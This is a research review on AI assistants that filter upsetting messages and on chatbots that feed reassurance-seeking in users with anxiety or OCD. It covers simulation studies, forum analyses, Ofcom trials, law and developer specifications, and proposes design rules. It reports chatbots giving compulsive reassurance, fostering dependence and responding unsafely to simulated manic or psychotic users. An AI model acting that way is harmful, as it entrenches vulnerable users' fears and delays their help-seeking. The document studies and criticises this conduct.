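Puffin had the longest trial of these prototypes. The ten creators who tested it made 41 filters, 23 to keep out things such as spam, hate speech and personal attacks, and 18 to find comments they wanted, such as questions and video ideas. The researchers had asked everyone to make at least one filter a week, so the total is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Better evidence is that six of the ten wanted to carry on afterwards. Those who didn't mostly said that they received too few comments to need help. The weekly surveys asked about ease of use and usefulness, but not about distress.

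The laboratory test of Promptimizer gives a reason to be cautious about users' opinions of their filters. All 16 students preferred guiding the filter themselves to letting software improve it automatically, and they rated the guided filter as better at its job. But the two filters were about equally accurate on the test comments, at 64% and 63%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the students' own effort, or a few memorable examples, may have swayed them. People who have spent an hour describing what hurts them could easily overrate a protective filter in the same way.

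A filter should bring relief at first whether it does lasting good or preserves fear, so an hour of contented browsing can't show which it does. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, who consulted two mental-health practitioners while designing DIY-MOD, say they don't know whether it would support long-term well-being or encourage unhealthy avoidance.

Users' opinions are still good evidence about whether people can operate a filter, which mistakes annoy them and whether they feel respected. Control may also be valuable in itself, since several DIY-MOD participants were relieved that they could look after themselves without reporting posts that broke no rules.

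The strongest claim for DIY-MOD is that it could bring people back to places they have left, such as the support forums that the woman with the centipede phobia gave up. Researchers could count how many people like her return, and how many later loosen the filter or turn it off. That would take months of use and a comparison group without the filter.

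## Tests of chatbots with anxious users

An assistant can shield its user without hiding anything. Suppose the woman has read all of the Friday message and asks her assistant whether "you still can't turn up on time" means her former partner is preparing a custody case. The assistant says this is unlikely. She then asks for a polite excuse to miss the parents' evening, where she would have to sit near him, and for a way to hand over the children without meeting him.

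A separate handover is a sensible precaution if he is dangerous, but if he is only unpleasant, the assistant has helped her avoid a doubt, a parents' evening and a man she could have faced.

### How reassurance wears off

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, describes how reassurance seeking sustains itself. A possible threat makes the woman doubt, so she asks the assistant about it, and the answer brings relief. Then her certainty fades, perhaps because she realizes that the assistant hasn't seen last month's messages. Her anxiety returns, and she asks again with more detail.

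More information doesn't end the loop, because missing information isn't its cause. Some anxious people find any uncertainty hard to bear, and an answer of "unlikely" still leaves some. As with other safety behaviours, the woman may also credit the assistant for her calm. Wang adds that reassurance tends to lose its effect, so people need more for the same relief.

Other people usually interrupt repeated requests for reassurance. The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude, interviewed by Hepburn for *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, gives the example of someone who keeps asking a partner whether the stove is off. After three or four times, the partner stops answering and asking becomes embarrassing. A chatbot doesn't get tired of answering, and people don't feel embarrassed to keep asking it.

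Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, say the partner supplies "therapeutic friction", the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person has to sit through to learn that nothing bad follows. The amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get and how often the person can ask. Chatbots can remove nearly all of it, because a user can rephrase the question until the answer fits. A very patient mother could do the same, and Zaboski and colleagues don't claim that machines are uniquely bad. They also don't think that refusing every question would be good for patients.

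### What clinicians argue

Aboujaoude and the psychologist Ashleigh Golden extend this reasoning beyond OCD in their 2026 paper, *A Transdiagnostic Model*. According to Wang's summary, they argue that chatbots can strengthen intolerance of uncertainty, avoidance, reassurance seeking and a compulsive need to know. These tendencies occur in several anxiety disorders, so the argument also covers many people without OCD.

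One of Aboujaoude's patients is a perfectionist who travels for work. He used to spend three or four hours planning a trip, looking for the best route, connection and price. With a chatbot he spends 10 to 12 hours, because it will always help him look for something slightly better. A colleague or a travel agent would have lost patience. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in some people who had none before.

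This is clinical opinion, illustrated with cases. A psychiatrist sees people whose habits have become a problem and rarely sees those who asked a chatbot once and felt better. Other clinicians agree with him. The Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* describes clients who ask AI to predict outcomes or analyse a social encounter, and who feel better briefly but worse over time. *Understanding or undermining?* (2026) adds social withdrawal and delays in seeking help as possible harms. Their agreement is less convincing because they all reason from much the same theory of avoidance.

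Zaboski and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no study had tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure. They argue by analogy with relatives. When families answer a patient's repeated questions or help with rituals, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. But there is another possible explanation for this, since families probably give more help to the people who are most ill.

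### Nine chatbots and 30 invented users

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far. In its system, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a troubled user and talks to a chatbot, so the test used no patients. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which is a strong fear of abandonment) with six intents, or things the user wants from the conversation, to create 30 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The researchers instructed it to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards the intent without revealing that intent.

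Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of risk or quality. One measure covers avoidance and reassurance loops, and the broadest is called "concerning behaviour". The table describes the six profiles with OCD and gives their scores for concerning behaviour.

| Intent | What the simulated user with OCD did | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance and avoidance | Asked for guarantees that a feared event wouldn't happen, and asked again whenever the doubt returned | Low |
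| Belief validation | Asked whether having a horrible thought proved that they were dangerous or immoral | Low |
| Minimisation | Described time-consuming rituals as just being careful | Low |
| Glorification | Presented constant checking as a sign of high moral standards | Low |
| Dependence | Made the chatbot their main way of calming down | Higher |
| Risky action | Asked for help in making their rituals more efficient | Higher |

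A language model had produced the ratings, so the researchers recruited 27 doctors, nearly all in Britain, to check them. They showed the doctors 375 single exchanges without saying which chatbot had replied or how the model had scored the exchange. The doctors rated 80% of the invented users' messages as broadly plausible or better. Their safety ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange.

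The model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, which wasn't very well. Most of the doctors didn't give a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners. A doctor with no training in OCD might see a warm, reassuring answer as good care. A psychiatrist on the research team also rated a third of the conversations in full.

### Why reassurance scored low

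Weilnhammer and colleagues found concerning chatbot behaviour with nearly every user profile, the most with psychosis and mania and the least with OCD. Among user intents, they found the least when users wanted reassurance or quick relief, the intent closest to the case of an assistant that shields people.

The choice of chatbot mattered less for OCD than for other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine overall and Grok 4 the least safe. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did especially badly with manic users, but about as well as the other chatbots with users who had OCD. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored lower when users sought reassurance or avoidance than when they had some other intents, such as glorification. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

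Concern tended to rise as conversations went on, steeply with mania and psychosis and more gradually with OCD, depression and insecure attachment. Most conversations had stopped before the tenth turn, so the researchers later extended them to ten, which raised the average score by only 0.23 points. But someone with OCD may ask the same question for months. A reviewer points out in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

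The low scores might mean that chatbots handle reassurance seeking well. A user who repeatedly demands guarantees is a typical case of OCD, and language models have presumably learned from textbooks that describe such cases. They may do worse with a woman who asks about a custody case and never mentions a disorder.

The scoring may also have missed the harm. Telling someone that the door is probably locked looks trivial beside encouraging a manic user to stop sleeping, so a broad measure of concern will rank it low. The turn-by-turn scores also rated each exchange alone, so the fifth "yes, it's locked" looks the same as the first, even though the repetition keeps the cycle of reassurance going. The whole-conversation ratings avoid this problem, but only across ten turns. When the researchers compared the kinds of risk in each conversation, the ones involving OCD did lean towards dependence,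 avoidance and reassurance.

Wang's bachelor's thesis, completed in July 2026, gives some reason to doubt the scoring. Wang collected Reddit posts about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and used a language model, checked against human annotators, to confirm that the posters were seeking reassurance. Wang then gave the posts to four newer models and looked in the replies for specific behaviours that would keep people seeking reassurance. These behaviours were common in all four models.

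Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, whose weights anyone can download, more often gave immediate, confident reassurance or told the person what to do. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 set more limits, but they often invited the user to keep reasoning with them. For someone who can't stop going over a doubt, that invitation may be no better than reassurance. The two studies don't really conflict, because Wang counted reassurance and SIM-VAIL mostly measured how alarming the replies were. Neither study tracked what happened to a person afterwards.

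A reviewer of SIM-VAIL raised a fairer objection to this whole line of testing, asking why chatbots should be expected to do better than people who know nothing about OCD, who also reassure by default. Weilnhammer and colleagues answer that chatbots are always available and sound authoritative, so they shouldn't repeat patterns that clinicians know to be harmful, even if an untrained friend would do the same. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but a chatbot that fails it may still be no worse for its user than an untrained friend or relative.

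### What people with OCD report

For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026), who has experience of OCD, read 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on the disorder. The posters had OCD or said they did. In 31 of the posts, people described using AI to carry out a compulsion, which is something a person feels driven to do to relieve an unwanted thought. They asked for reassurance, confessed things or had the chatbot make decisions for them.

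Many posters recognized that they were seeking reassurance, used clinical terms such as "reassurance" and asked the forum how to stop. One said that a web search also reassures but can't address the details of a worry as ChatGPT does. Another found reassurance without looking for it, in the AI answers that now appear above search results.

Several people had turned to a chatbot to spare their families or friends. One supposed that friends now thought the OCD was improving because the questions had stopped. The simulations can't show this drawback. A sister who keeps getting the same question may eventually suggest professional help, but she can't if the questions go to a chatbot instead. That could matter a good deal, since Barkhuff notes that people often wait more than ten years between first symptoms and diagnosis.

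In one post, a writer who got anxious about emailing a supervisor described having ChatGPT help with the wording. This is consistent with an assistant helping someone avoid a feared task. Barkhuff counts it as a compulsion, though it could as easily be ordinary help with a difficult email. The answer depends on whether the writer can still send one without ChatGPT, which is unclear from the post. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a case report, tries to distinguish problematic use from ordinary help by whether it is repeated and goes beyond what is efficient or convenient.

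The posts describe what some people experience, and Barkhuff infers from them and from clinical theory that chatbots make OCD worse. In one post, the writer had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT and wondered whether it was to blame. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and took the ones that Reddit's search ranked as most relevant. People who are struggling to stop have more reason to post than people who are doing fine, so the figure of 31 in 100 can't be used to estimate how many people with OCD use chatbots this way.

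A wider search gives a more positive impression. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used language models to classify 5,126 posts about AI and emotional support from 47 mental-health forums, including 392 from an OCD forum. Most posts were neutral about AI, and more were positive than negative. People were most positive when the chatbot helped with a task or goal, such as reflecting or coping. Those who used it for companionship more often reported dependence or worsening symptoms.

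Patients' praise is hard to interpret, though. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Those with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients did, and more of them said a chatbot had helped in a personal crisis. The loop begins with real relief, so people caught in it would also say that a chatbot had helped.

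### Chatbots that push back

Some chatbots already interrupt the cycle of reassurance-seeking. One of Barkhuff's posters complained that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and wouldn't drop the point. Another reported that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. These posts show that both responses occur, but not which is typical.

SIM-VAIL gives a more systematic reason for optimism. The researchers took 518 conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply (7 or more out of 10), replaced that reply with a safer one and continued the conversation for up to five more turns. The later exchanges became safer, according to the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work. If people respond in the same way, a chatbot that declines to give a third guarantee might make the rest of the conversation safer. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users in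 these tests, and a frightened person might close the window and try another chatbot.

Those 518 conversations were among 720 with eight of the chatbots. Only two of the 90 conversations with the ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, qualified, so a much safer chatbot was possible even in 2025. The comparison favors Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat, because it also did the turn-by-turn scoring. In a separate check on whole conversations, models rated their own replies about 0.9 points more leniently than other models did, which is too small a bias to explain such a large gap.

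Chatbots can also deliver treatment. Woebot and Wysa, which predate the current language models, taught users cognitive behavioural therapy methods in a structured way. Chatbots based on language models have shown potential as clinical tools in the first systematic reviews and meta-analyses, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Aboujaoude accepts that early research on specialised chatbots is encouraging in some cases, but he doesn't think they are ready for general use.

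This is a counterexample to the idea that talking to a machine about a fear must make the fear worse. A program that sets someone a task, such as leaving the house after checking the door once, uses the same technology to do the opposite of reassuring them. Some of Barkhuff's posters were considering using general chatbots this way, to plan their own exposure exercises. An everyday assistant could still be harmful, because it mostly does what its user asks, and an anxious user asks for relief, whereas a therapy program has a set purpose for the session.

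### Which came first

According to the scoping review, surveys find that between 24% and 48.7% of chatbot users turn to chatbots for help with their mental health. Nobody knows how many of these people ask the same question repeatedly. The simulations don't show this, because the researchers designed the simulated users to provoke bad replies. The University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

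The best evidence on cause is thin, but it suggests that chatbots aren't making users more anxious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. That would explain why anxious patients use chatbots more, even if chatbots don't harm them. Still, this is one study of teenagers, and dependence on AI is much broader than asking for reassurance.

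An experiment could separate the possibilities. Zaboski and colleagues suggest keeping the source of an answer the same and varying its properties, such as how certain it sounds. Researchers could give anxious volunteers an assistant that either answers every repeat of a question or answers once and then refers back to that answer. After some months, they could compare how often each group asks and how afraid they are. Real products would complicate the comparison because many assistants remember past conversations, whereas SIM-VAIL's chatbots started afresh each time. An assistant with a memory could detect that a user is asking her ninth question about custody since Monday, but it could also get better at finding words that calm her.

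Chatbots may already be interfering with research on exposure therapy. A patient in a trial can touch a doorknob as instructed, then go home and ask a chatbot whether she could have caught something. If she doesn't improve, the researchers may conclude that exposure failed. Zaboski and colleagues point out that standard intake questionnaires include no questions about AI, and that patients may not think to mention it.

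## Design rules for an assistant that filters

Assistants already filter people's messages, so designers have to choose settings before anyone has run trials to find out which are best. The findings so far suggest eight rules, some much better supported than others.

In the table, "strong" means that several experiments tested the rule's central claim and their results mostly agreed. "Suggestive" means that at least one study suggests the claim is true, but with different material or without random assignment. "Untested" means that the rule is based on reasoning about what could go wrong.

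| Rule | Support | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first whether the threat is real | Suggestive | In experiments, fear faded once the shocks had stopped |
| Filter only what the user names | Suggestive | Symptoms rose under a broad filter that nobody had requested |
| Describe briefly what the filter holds back | Suggestive | Brief descriptions of images did not add to anxiety |
| Keep it retrievable | Untested | Filters make many mistakes, but no trial has compared keeping messages with deleting them |
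| Always pass on facts that need action | Untested | None beyond plausible cases of missed threats and deadlines |
| Treat messages from friends more lightly than those from strangers | Suggestive | Hiding posts did more harm in feeds with more posts from peers |
| Set a date to review or loosen the filter | Suggestive | People rarely revisit their settings unprompted |
| Do not take immediate calm as proof of benefit | Strong | The slight advantage of precautions disappeared once people had to manage without them |

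Only the warning about immediate calm has strong support, and it concerns how to judge a filter, not how to build one. The grades don't measure how important each rule is. No experiment supports the rule to pass on facts that need action, but a designer should give it up last, because missing one request for consent to a child's operation could do more harm than reading a year of insults.

### Before the filter starts

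Laboratory evidence supports facing a feared thing only when the danger has ended, so an assistant needs to establish whether the sender is still dangerous. If he is, the filter can remove his insults for as long as the user likes, but it has to let through anything that hints at what he will do next. If he is harmless, the bigger risk is that filtering his messages keeps the user afraid of him.

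Nobody has tested whether asking users if a sender is dangerous helps, and they may give the wrong answer. Someone with an anxiety disorder may call a harmless relative dangerous, while someone living with abuse may play down the danger. Treating a harmless sender as dangerous may prolong some fear, but treating a dangerous sender as harmless could get someone hurt. When the answer is unclear, the assistant should assume the threat is real.

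The case for filtering only what the user names comes mainly from the six-week trial by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which nobody had asked for the filter. But no group in the trial chose its own filter, so the results can't show that choosing would have prevented the harm. Experiments by van Dis and colleagues also suggest a risk that filtering makes harmless messages seem dangerous, which a narrow filter may be less likely to do.

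People also seem to want narrow filters. YouGov's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026) draws on a five-day online community of 75 British adults and focus groups with 26 of them. Participants wanted detailed choices and an explanation of what each would change. Many worried that a filter would hide things they wanted to see, or that a platform's biases would determine what was removed.

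### What to leave in view

The assistant can describe a filtered message briefly, for example as "insults, and a question about Friday", so that the user knows what kind of thing she is missing without having to read it. The timing of the description may matter as much as its content. No study has compared a label that stays in the inbox all day with a daily list, but the label could remind her of the message each time she looks, whereas a list at an hour she has picked would remind her once.

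Many of the people YouGov questioned said they would rather have content covered, with the option to uncover it, than removed, because a cover let them prepare and decide for themselves whether to look. Some admitted that a cover might tempt them to look. When the content was hateful towards their own community, they often wanted to know what people were saying, and some wanted to be able to support those under attack. Most of the participants belonged to groups that online hate often targets, so other people may care less about either. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and trigger warnings don't make the people who like them any calmer.

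Keeping hidden messages instead of deleting them lets the user recover from the filter's mistakes and preserves evidence for a court. An assistant could put them in a separate folder to make them harder to open out of curiosity, but it is unknown whether such a small obstacle would deter anyone.

Facts can be hard to separate from insults because one sentence can contain both. Suppose a woman's former partner writes, "Sign it by Friday or I'll tell the judge what kind of mother you are." A summary that keeps only the deadline omits the threat, which her lawyer should hear about. A better summary would say that he wants the form signed by Friday and is threatening to criticise her as a parent in court. When the software can't determine whether a sentence matters, it should offer the exact words.

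The rule about friends is based on a correlation between the share of peers' posts in a feed and the harm from filtering, so it should be only a default. A filter might hide a stranger's sneering comment but show a cousin's until the user objects. The default shouldn't override a request about a particular person. A user who asks for protection from a former partner has already decided that his messages need more filtering than a stranger's.

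### How people set content controls

These rules leave most decisions to the user, but people's decisions depend heavily on how software presents the options. Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,500 British adults in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* The researchers worked for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy.

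Participants signed up for an invented platform and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts. The full feed contained 12 posts with hate, violence or misinformation, and the reduced feed contained two. Afterwards they could change their setting.

| Option selected in advance | Share who chose "Reduced sensitive content" |
|---|---|
| "All content types" | 15% |
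| Neither | 24% |
| Neither, with examples of sensitive content on the page | 29% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" | 42% |

The 42% comes from an extra test that the Behavioural Insights Team ran separately afterwards, so it is less comparable with the other figures.

In the main trial, 88% of participants kept their setting after browsing. Another 320 switched to the reduced feed, most often because something had upset them, and 111 switched to the full feed, most often because they were curious about what would change. The share with the reduced setting rose from about 24% to 30%.

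Contrary to what Shakhina and colleagues expected, people steered by a default did not regret it and switch more often than others. A user leaving a setting unchanged is therefore weak evidence that it suits them. Some people may have taken the pre-selected option as a recommendation, and others may not have cared much. Few looked for more information. Only five people in the comparison group clicked a link to learn what "sensitive" meant, and 73% of those who could skip a short tutorial did so.

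A single switch may be too crude. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports a trial with over 3,650 British adults. When the controls offered detailed choices, more than seven in ten people used them to reduce sensitive content. Changing the wording had no effect. Visual cues led more people to choose safer settings, but people sometimes found them less trustworthy.

The seven in ten can't be compared directly with the 24% in the earlier trial. Detailed controls let someone who dislikes only violent videos hide those and keep everything else, and turning on just one control may count as reducing exposure. Still, the result supports letting people name what troubles them. Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025) suggests that making a control easier to reach isn't enough, because an easier "Hide Post" button led to more hidden posts but not to more people hiding them.

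People don't always keep protective defaults. When "Reduced sensitive content" was already selected, more than half of adults rejected it. But Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports a trial in which 8,918 adults and teenagers had default restrictions on location sharing, suggested contacts and direct messages. About three quarters opened their settings when prompted, and 92% of those kept every restriction. Explaining the risks and asking people to confirm changes made no difference, although so few people changed anything that the trial could hardly have detected one.

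One reason for the difference may be that participants in the larger trial lost nothing by leaving the restrictions on, because their mock platform had no messaging. Someone whose assistant hides real mail by default has more to lose, but she may never notice the missing messages.

These results make filtering by default hard to justify for adults. Many people with no strong view would keep the default, and symptoms rose in the trial that hid posts silently. An assistant can instead ask users at set-up what they want filtered, give examples, and leave every option unselected.

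None of these trials measured whether people with a reduced feed felt better weeks later. Ofcom's *Understanding online choices, preferences and welfare* explains that economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, which is risky when platforms strongly influence those choices.

### When to loosen the filter

People seldom review their settings unless something prompts them to. In a companion trial that Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes, everyone started with the full feed. Only 4% of people who saw no prompt checked their content settings, compared with 17% to 23% of those who saw one. A prompt that stressed how easy the settings were to change worked better than one about taking control. Prompts also worked slightly better after people had disliked a sensitive post than at the start of browsing.

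An assistant should probably not ask whether a filter is still needed just after something upsetting, when the user is more likely to tighten it. It could wait for a quiet day, report whether the hidden messages have become milder, and mention that one tap will bring the filter back.

If users leave filters on out of inertia, an end date works better than a reminder, because the filter stops unless the user renews it. Some of YouGov's participants imagined using filters temporarily, when certain content was affecting their well-being. But a filter on a dangerous sender should stay on until the user turns it off, since a forgotten end date could expose her to a month of abusive messages at once.

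The benefit of loosening a filter is less certain. An assistant could do so in stages, from summaries to mild messages in full and then to everything, but this method comes from therapy, and its value is unproven even there.

There is much better evidence that early calm is misleading, because the small advantage of precautions in Lancaster's meta-analysis did not last after people stopped taking them. A company that surveys its customers only while their filters are running could therefore mistake temporary relief for lasting benefit. After two months of use, it could instead ask volunteers with no dangerous contacts to turn the filter off for a week, and compare their distress with that of similar people who had never used one. Randomly assigning volunteers to use a filter or not at the start would make the comparison fair.

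### What the law and developers require

British law treats content filters for adults as optional tools. The user empowerment duties in section 15 of the Online Safety Act apply to "Category 1" services. These include YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X, according to *Big social media firms would have to give users more feed control* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Such platforms must offer adults features that reduce their chance of encountering certain content or alert them to it, as far as this is proportionate. The features must be easy to access. Platforms must also offer every registered adult the choice to keep or change each default as early as possible, and keep offering it until the person decides. Section 15 doesn't specify what the default should be.

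Section 16 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits the content in question to users' posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, that abuse people for characteristics such as race, sex or disability, or that incite hatred on similar grounds. The list does not include family quarrels or illness, and an assistant that sorts its user's email is not a social media platform.

Ofcom consulted until 2 October 2026 on a draft code that would put these duties into practice. Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) lists eight measures. Adults could choose to filter out one or more categories of content or to see a warning or blur over it, and they could mute or block accounts. The proposals resemble the rule of filtering only what the user names, although the platform would define the categories.

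Developers' own rules are closer to an assistant's situation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. It also asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

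For filtering, this seems to mean that the assistant may say once that hiding a relative's messages could have drawbacks, and should then hide them. It also seems to rule out filtering without telling the user, even with kind intentions. The text does not specify how much weight long-term flourishing should have when it conflicts with the user's wishes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Its aims include following instructions, respecting users' freedom and behaving safely, and a request for heavy filtering can bring these aims into conflict. Models don't always meet the intentions described in such documents. In tests by OpenAI, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec.

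Minors have less freedom to choose. Ofcom says British law already requires services to protect children from content that is harmful but not criminal, whereas the proposed tools for adults are optional. In June 2026 the British government also announced a ban on social media for under-16s, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Protective defaults influence children's choices too. In an earlier trial, Ofcom reports, nearly seven in ten children kept "Don't recommend harmful content" when it was already selected, while about half chose it when nothing was selected.

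In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* summarises them as putting safety ahead of competing values, encouraging real-world support, speaking to teenagers as teenagers and being open about what the assistant is. The emphasis on real-world support is the most relevant to reliance. If a 15-year-old asked an assistant following these principles to hide all her father's messages, it would presumably encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts.

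### A sister and an illness

Suppose a man tells his assistant, without giving a reason, to hide all email from his sister and every mention of cancer. His sister may be bullying him, or she may be ill and writing about her treatment. He may have had cancer, or he may be convinced that he has it now.

The assistant can start filtering immediately and ask questions afterwards. An hour of filtering is unlikely to entrench a fear, and a delay would leave the user exposed to whatever prompted the request. The assistant should then ask whether his sister has threatened him. If she has, it should still show him anything that suggests what she might do next. It should also ask whether he is waiting for medical news.

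Taken literally, the cancer filter would hide a hospital's invitation to a screening test, along with charity appeals, news stories and the user's Cancer horoscope. It needs narrowing, because he may want to avoid only stories about people dying of the disease.

The assistant can set the rest itself and tell him what it has done. It might write: "Her emails are in a separate folder. On Sundays I'll tell you how many came and roughly what they were about. I'll pass on anything you need to act on. This stops in four weeks unless you renew it." Because she is his sister, it could also offer to let ordinary family news through. The evidence for doing this is thin, so it shouldn't press him if he declines.

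Suppose his sister emails him that she has breast cancer and carries an inherited mutation, and that her doctor advises close relatives to be tested. The email matches both filters, and he may need it more than anything else in his inbox. The assistant can't explain why it matters without mentioning what he asked not to see.

The assistant should therefore have agreed with him at the start how to handle medical news. It could tell him that his family has sent health information that is relevant to him, and let him choose when to read it or ask his doctor to go through it with him. Such a vague notice may worry him, but hiding the email could make him miss the chance of an early test.

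After four weeks, he says that life has been peaceful. Both filters were running, so it probably would have been peaceful even if he were as afraid as before. If his sister isn't dangerous, the assistant could offer to show him one of her ordinary emails. He would learn more about his fear from his reaction to it than from the quiet month.

He might object that he asked for an email filter and the assistant responded like a therapist. An ordinary mail program would have set up the filter without comment, and the assistant knows very little about his life. Its questions could make him feel fragile, as trigger warnings may have done to some people. Askell and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

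The objection is a good reason to ask only questions whose answers change what the filter does. The assistant can ask "Has she threatened you?" because the answer determines which emails get through. The answer to "Why do you think her emails upset you so much?" wouldn't change the filter, so the assistant should leave that question to people he has chosen to confide in.

Clinicians might object that this makes the assistant too obedient. Suppose the man fears illness, and over two months he adds "tumour", "hospital" and "doctor" to the list and starts asking every evening whether any bad news has come. Each request is reasonable by itself, but together they look like avoidance and reassurance seeking, and the assistant makes both easy.

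No study has shown that a filter he controls would make such a fear worse, so refusing would deny him relief to prevent a harm that may not happen. But the assistant can see the list growing, so it could point this out once, ask whether he still wants the new words hidden, and mention that treatments exist for fear of illness. It could also answer his nightly question by referring him to Sunday's summary, which would give him some practice at waiting.

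An assistant that points out the pattern is doing more than running the filter, and the user may resent it. A friend who noticed the same thing would probably mention it too, and the user can ignore the remark, though people with the strongest fears may be the most likely to do so. A user who is already in treatment could work out a timetable with his therapist for loosening the filter and give it to the assistant.
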